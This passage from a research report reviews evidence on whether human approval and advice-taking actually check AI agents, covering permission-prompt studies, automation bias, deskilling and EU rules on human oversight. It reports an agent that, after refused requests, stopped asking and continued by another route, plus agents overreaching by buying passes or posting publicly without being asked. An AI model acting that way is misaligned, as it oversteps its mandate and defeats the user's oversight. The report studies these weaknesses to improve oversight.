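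So the interruptions are good evidence that people steer their agents, but weak evidence that they catch harmful actions. People also interrupt after the agent has started, and by then the 4,800 pounds may already have left the account.

### People without a software background

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment, run without a company sponsor, on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

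The 34 people who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Another 44 people reviewed only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, because an automated reviewer had allowed the other eight. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so the shorter list of prompts didn't appear to make people more careful. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anybody.

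The remaining 35 people set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked the least, at about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreach they were then prompted about. Yan had also asked them beforehand about some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a person was later prompted to approve something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Yan added extra people to this group after the random assignment had finished, but the result was similar without them.

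Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. A firm would therefore learn very little about how well its bookkeeper controls her agent by asking whether she feels in control of it.

Overreach isn't always harmful, though, which partly explains why people approved so much of it. Nearly 90% of those asked to approve every action let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% allowed the public post. Even people who set out to label risky actions disagree about them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent failures to catch a bad action are therefore disagreements about whether it was bad. This is less of a problem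 for Anthropic's test, whose commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

### Showing people more

When people approve one action at a time, they can miss a problem that began several steps earlier, such as the agent's change to the supplier's record an hour before the payment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing more on the approval screen helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user wants an outside auditor to get only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into the file it asks to send.

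Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each review 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them bad, using one of four approval screens. The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in one sentence, for example, that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows.

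| Screen | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals refused | Median seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| Details, instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the adjusted difference between the last two designs could easily be zero. With each of these two designs, people still approved too many of the violations that ran through several steps (7 of 30).

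This is the best result anybody has reported for human approval of an agent's actions, but the reviewer's job was easier in the experiment because half of all proposals were bad. If only 10 in 1,000 were bad and people kept the same habits, they would stop seven or eight of the bad ones with the best screen and refuse about 141 good ones. With the simplest screen, they would stop four or five and refuse about 82. People would not keep refusing that many good actions for long. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of single actions of any kind, so they are already much less suspicious than the volunteers were, and a better screen would probably help less in daily use than it did in the experiment.

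How often bad actions appeared may also help explain why the experiments' results differ so much. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session, Yan's participants faced seven bad actions out of 18, and Hossain's faced six out of 12. People tended to stop a larger share of bad actions when they met them more often. This explanation is tentative, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and screens. If it is right, bad actions would be hardest to catch in real work, where they are rare.

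### Checking finished work

People might do better if they could test an agent's work instead of judging a proposal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks provided but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were also told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

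Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a much better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of that difference is presumably the time the repair took.

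The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had openly failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are tiny, but a visible failure seems to make people more careful, and the effect seems to wear off quickly. Halfway through, the programmers also saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% after it. Practice could account for some of the rise, but the result gives some support to the idea of planting false invoices and telling the bookkeeper afterwards which ones she missed.

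More skilled programmers also fixed more of the defects. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill at the task seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes more than experience with agents does, which is an argument for having the bookkeeper approve payments rather than the person who set up the software.

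A display can also make people more confident without making them right. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed errors when reading through lists of an agent's steps. They then built a clearer display, which made people more confident, especially when their judgments were wrong. The researchers suspect that the display's rows of green ticks partly caused this.

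It may be easier to reduce the number of bad actions that reach people than to make people better at spotting them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problem actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct them.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can show how people who use agents every day treat approval prompts, though they can't measure how often people catch bad actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without looking closely. For individual kinds,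 the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review happens afterwards, when the developer has a list of changes to read, whereas an approval request arrives in the middle of other work and requires the developer to predict what an action will do. Code review can also miss a harmful action, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

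Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more prompts. Developers working on systems where a failure could hurt somebody also reported approving more actions without reading them than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

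Some of these approvals are reasonable. A developer who has run the same test command a hundred times doesn't need to study it again, and Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than an error. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds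 I have to click something".

However, they reported checking some requests more closely than others. About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. In addition, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands with full control of the machine. If people really behave this way, they may catch the worst actions more often than an average over all prompts suggests. Anthropic's result casts doubt on this, since its testers approved most of the commands even though the danger was clear. But those testers weren't protecting anything of their own, so both findings could be true.

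An agent may also work around a refusal. One of the interviewees turned down several of an agent's requests while debugging, and found that it stopped asking and continued in a different way. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. For example, a bookkeeper who refuses a payment to a new account presumably also doesn't want the agent to send the money there in two smaller amounts.

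### Trials that would settle the question

Evidence is still missing on how often people catch bad actions in their own work, measured by someone who doesn't sell the agent. Researchers could recruit developers and office staff who already use agents, and occasionally mix a fake request to approve a bad action in with their real ones. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, so they would be more watchful at first, but a trial lasting several months would give that effect time to fade.

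Such a trial should vary the number of prompts and their content separately. Some people would see five requests a day and others fifty. Within each group, some would get a short description while others would also see the evidence and the likely consequence. If fatigue is the main problem, people with five requests should catch far more bad actions. If the main problem is lack of information, the fuller screen should help in both groups. Wu and colleagues also propose testing whether previews of an action's effects improve decisions or only raise confidence, and whether people review less closely as requests pile up. Turan has modelled how a reviewer's attention declines, but did not test the model on people.

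Researchers would also need to vary how rare the bad requests are, count the good requests that people refuse, and have an automated reviewer check every request. That would show whether a person with something to lose catches bad requests that the reviewer misses, which Anthropic's testers almost never did.

If each person saw one false request, about 185 people in each group would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 14% from one of 25%. Getting access to the products is a bigger obstacle than recruiting enough people, but Anthropic has set a precedent by letting three outside research groups study data on how people use Claude and publishing the combined figures from each project.

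The firm can get a rough answer for its own bookkeeper sooner. If she stopped 30 of the 40 planted invoices in the earlier example, her true catch rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. Even 60% is far above the rate for Anthropic's testers.

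## Does a person who receives AI advice still decide independently?

If the bookkeeper types in whatever transfer an advice-only agent recommends, a forger gets the money just as surely as if the agent had paid. Oracles and tool AI therefore add protection only if the person receiving the advice sometimes rejects it when it is wrong.

### People and AI, apart and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper uses Hedges' g to compare tasks with different scoring. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, with a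 small correction for sample size.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Person and AI together, against the better of the two alone (g) |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI can fill in the routine parts of a creative task while the person supplies the idea. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision,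 and the person then has to choose between the two decisions.

On two tasks from a single study, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone only when people were better at the task than the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

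These results suggest that people don't simply copy the AI. Copying it on the hotel reviews would have given a score of 73%, but the participants departed from its advice, and on balance this made their answers worse. Doctors can do the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither order was clearly better than the AI alone.

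The 2024 analysis mostly covered systems older than today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

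### Conversation and one-way advice

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026), Riedl and Weidmann dispute the discouraging average result. They analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

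Copying can't explain all of this, because people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. Practice doesn't seem to explain it either, since the gains remained in an analysis that accounted for learning and tiredness. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice and explanations but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from people accepting advice that was correct.

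Being able to question the adviser seems to matter. A screen that just displays "pay" gives the bookkeeper no way to do this, and she might do better if she could ask the agent where it got the account number. The gain may shrink as models improve, because a person has less to add when the model rarely fails.

Conversation can also make bad advice more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to argue for a chosen answer, whether true or false. People changed their minds much more often after a conversation than after a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". The models in Riedl and Weidmann's data were there to help, but a dishonest adviser, or an honest one misled by a forged email, would have the same conversational advantages.

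### Measuring how far advice moves people

Average scores can't show how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence *automation bias*. One way to measure it is to record a person's own judgement, show them the AI's, and count how often they abandon a correct judgement for an incorrect suggestion. Anchoring is a matter of degree, in which an early piece of information pulls a later estimate towards itself. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

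weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with a working AI system's estimate beside each one. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

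The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count automation bias, the researchers set a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test needs, and treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 counted as automation bias and made up about 7% of all assisted judgements. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger.

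In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less strongly. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's estimates.

A weight near 0.5 roughly averages the two estimates, which is sensible if they are equally good and independent. Some of the 38 switches behind the 7% figure may be ordinary inconsistency. Everyone had the AI's help in the second round, so the experiment didn't measure how often an expert would have crossed the threshold just by judging the same image twice.

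A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

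Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all assisted judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. If the 37-point drop for the most experienced radiologists were spread over all 40 mammograms, it would come to about 11 readings in 100. The mammogram figures are more useful to a firm worried about forged invoices because they measure what happens when the advice is wrong.

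Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that four of the studies it collected found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks like their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

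### When it is rational to follow the adviser

Following an AI often makes sense, even if its advice is sometimes wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper and the agent disagree about 100 invoices, each of which is either genuine or forged, and the agent is right about 90 of them. If q is the agent's accuracy and she overrides it at random in a share r of these cases, her expected accuracy is:

(1 − r)q + r(1 − q) = q − r(2q − 1)

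If an AI's recommendations are right more than half the time, a person who overrides them at random will be right less often, on average, the more she overrides. For example, if 90 of 100 recommendations are right and she overrides ten at random, she will on average correct one mistake and introduce nine, which leaves 82 decisions right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways in which a person can fall short. She may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. They call the resulting losses reliance loss and discrimination loss. If the evidence available to the bookkeeper is good enough to identify all ten of the agent's mistakes, the losses look like this:

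| What she does | Decisions right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the agent | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Overrides ten at random | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| Overrides ten, of which six are mistakes | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| Overrides exactly the ten mistakes | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The bookkeeper who always follows the agent is acting reasonably if she can't tell its mistakes from its successes. But then the agent has decided all 100 cases, and her typing gives the firm no protection. The firm needs her to be able to tell when the agent is wrong. An override rate can't show whether she can, since the last three rows have the same rate and very different results.

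She can also put off deciding until she knows more. If a phone call takes five minutes, calling about all 100 invoices would take a little over eight hours. If the agent's ten mistakes were all recommendations to pay forged invoices of 4,800 pounds each, the calls would save 48,000 pounds.

AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments asking 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it couldn't count as sensible delegation. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers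 from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little. People who won ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one asked the AI less often and got more answers right. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before each question, 8% of those with AI declined to answer, up from 2% but still far below the 41% of those without it. The questions were trivial, and participants had little reason to suspect that the AI was so bad at them. A bookkeeper with her employer's money at stake would probably hesitate more, but "I don't know, hold it" is the answer she should give about an unfamiliar account.

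### Advice in everyday conversations

People also take AI advice on decisions that have no correct answer to check it against. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But it also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that was badly justified.

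Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for such distortion. For example, users who ask an AI to settle every moral question create that potential, whether or not the answers match their own values.

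A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Anthropic reports severe ratings in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild ratings were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

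Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The AI could not send anything in these cases, so users sent the messages themselves, but the AI had made most of the decision.

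The true rates of harm are probably higher, because people who regret a decision may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. The larger model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. People evidently don't notice the problem at the time, or don't mind it, so a firm can't rely on staff to complain about an adviser that does too much of their thinking.

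### Skills that fade with use

A person who can judge advice may lose that ability after months of taking it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The 19 doctors studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI's help.

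The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. But the average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones stayed about the same.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might have missed more because they were tired or hurried, not because of the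 AI. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in more examinations with AI (44.7%) than without it (36.7%). A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill in return for this higher detection rate, as long as the AI is always available and seldom wrong. The loss matters more if the doctor is also supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that newcomers who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. A new bookkeeper who has only read an agent's summaries would not know what the supplier's invoices normally look like.

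### A second source, and experience of failure

Defenders of AI advice reply that people can check it against something else. How well this works depends on the source, and explanations from the same AI may not help. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't correct this.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two ways for people to check an AI model's answers. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

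Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't, and they expect that advantage to shrink as models learn more. A phone call to the supplier should remain useful, because it gives the bookkeeper information that even a very capable agent couldn't get from a forged email.

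Another reply is that people can learn where an adviser fails. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they are also trained to use it. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience by having them discuss five questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up trusting the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one.

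So people can learn from an adviser's failures only if they find out about them. A bookkeeper may not discover that she has paid a forger until the real supplier complains weeks later. Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong half the time could move people towards false answers. Jones and colleagues also found little sign that people resisted false claims more than true ones. In Guo's terms, feedback seems to have reduced reliance loss by teaching people how much to trust the adviser, while doing little to help them tell which advice was wrong. A real agent that errs once in 200 invoices would give the bookkeeper far fewer mistakes to learn from.

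### Planting errors in real decisions

None of these studies follows people who use an AI adviser in their own jobs and measures what they do when its advice is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skills over time. Researchers could test both with a trial like the one suggested for approval requests. They would plant false recommendations among the real ones in accounts departments for six months or more, and block any payments that the false ones led to.

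The researchers would randomly assign some clerks to work with the AI's recommendations and others to work without them. Both groups would receive the same planted forgeries, and the AI would recommend that the first group pay them. The difference in how many forgeries each group paid would measure the harm done by the bad advice. For a small random sample of invoices, clerks in the first group would also record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds. The researchers couldn't do this for every invoice, because deciding first may make people more independent.

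Once a month, everyone would process a batch without AI to reveal any loss of skill. The comparison group would rule out explanations such as a busier office, which the colonoscopy study couldn't do. A similar trial in hospitals would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, if the results were independent. It would need somewhat more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

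The trial should also tell half of the advised clerks about each planted error soon after they handle it, and count how often both halves reject good advice. If clerks who receive feedback stop most of the forgeries and still pay the genuine bills, having a person make the transfer is a safeguard, at least in offices that provide such feedback. If they become suspicious of everything, they have learned to trust the agent less without learning when it is wrong. If they pay nearly every forgery the agent recommends, the firm would be about as safe giving the agent the payment tool.

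## When does the law treat a decision as a person's own?

When an AI recommends something and a person agrees, courts and regulators have to decide who made the decision without waiting for the results of such a trial. Their answer can determine whether the process was legal, what the company must explain and who gets the blame. Most of the rules protect individuals such as loan applicants and patients, so they would seldom apply to the firm's invoice. But they deal with people who, like the bookkeeper, can reject a recommendation and may rarely do so.

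### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

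SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

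Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The CJEU held that the score met all three conditions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to cover calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

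The CJEU also saw that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A credit score has no effect until a lender acts on it, so in engineering terms it is only a recommendation. The law can treat it as the decision if lenders nearly always follow it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this part of the judgment depends on a finding of fact about what banks do. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another, and SCHUFA couldn't change that by relabelling it.

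### Proving that the lender relied on the score

Applicants rarely know how a bank reached its decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed about whether applicants must prove that their SCHUFA credit score was decisive. A court in Bayreuth presumed that it was unless SCHUFA showed otherwise, partly because lenders pay for the score, and awarded the applicant 3,000 euros. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof about the individual loan and dismissed the claims, noting that banks must also consider factors such as income and assets.

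The Wiesbaden court finally decided OQ's case in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she had applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan. Her score was 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The bank argued that the score was one factor among many. The court applied Article 22 anyway, partly because the bank used a scoring model made specially for this type of loan. It held that SCHUFA could keep its formula secret but had to explain which data had affected her score, in order of influence, and how changes in that data would have altered the score. The decision followed a February 2025 CJEU ruling that, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, linked such explanations to a person's ability to contest the decision.

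Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in October 2026, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that four cases must go back to Dresden for a new hearing. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) explains that if a refusal comes soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts should now presume that the score caused it. Hubrig welcomes this but objects that people can't demand a detailed explanation until they have lost something because of a score, such as a loan or a flat. The presumption seems fair, because applicants can't obtain the evidence. SCHUFA can't see how a bank reached its decision either, but it can ask its own customers. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November, which PayTechLaw describes as an attempt to supply the legal basis that Article 22 requires.

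### When a person's review is enough

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, and an Austrian case shows what can persuade a court of this. The public employment service, AMS, piloted software that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and this sorting affected the support they could get. The data protection regulator banned the software in 2020. In 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling to it (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). A lower court then had to examine how advisers used the software.

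In September 2025, that court found that the advisers made the decision. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before making an assessment. They were trained in factors the software ignored, such as debts, housing and motivation. They could correct the software's result, and the software couldn't overwrite their correction. Offices also tracked these corrections so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every result.

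The regulator had argued that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation anyway. The court saw no indication that the advisers would, given their guidelines and the controls. This answer is fairly weak, because the regulator doubted that advisers would disagree with the software, and the guidelines and controls show only that they could. The interview is better evidence, since it gave advisers information that the software didn't have.

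### What the AI Act requires of the design

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
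- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A system could meet all these requirements even if its overseers never overrode it, because Article 14 is about what they are able to do. It requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, and awareness may not help much. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful about approving actions.

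Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of two officers catches 60 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, about 16 of the 100 will get past both. If they find the same faces confusing, as many as 40 could get past both, in which case the second officer would add nothing. EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is deemed disproportionate under that law.

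These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes, on which systems count as high-risk and what users must be told. The guidelines don't cover how to show that oversight works.

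### Medical software that a doctor can check

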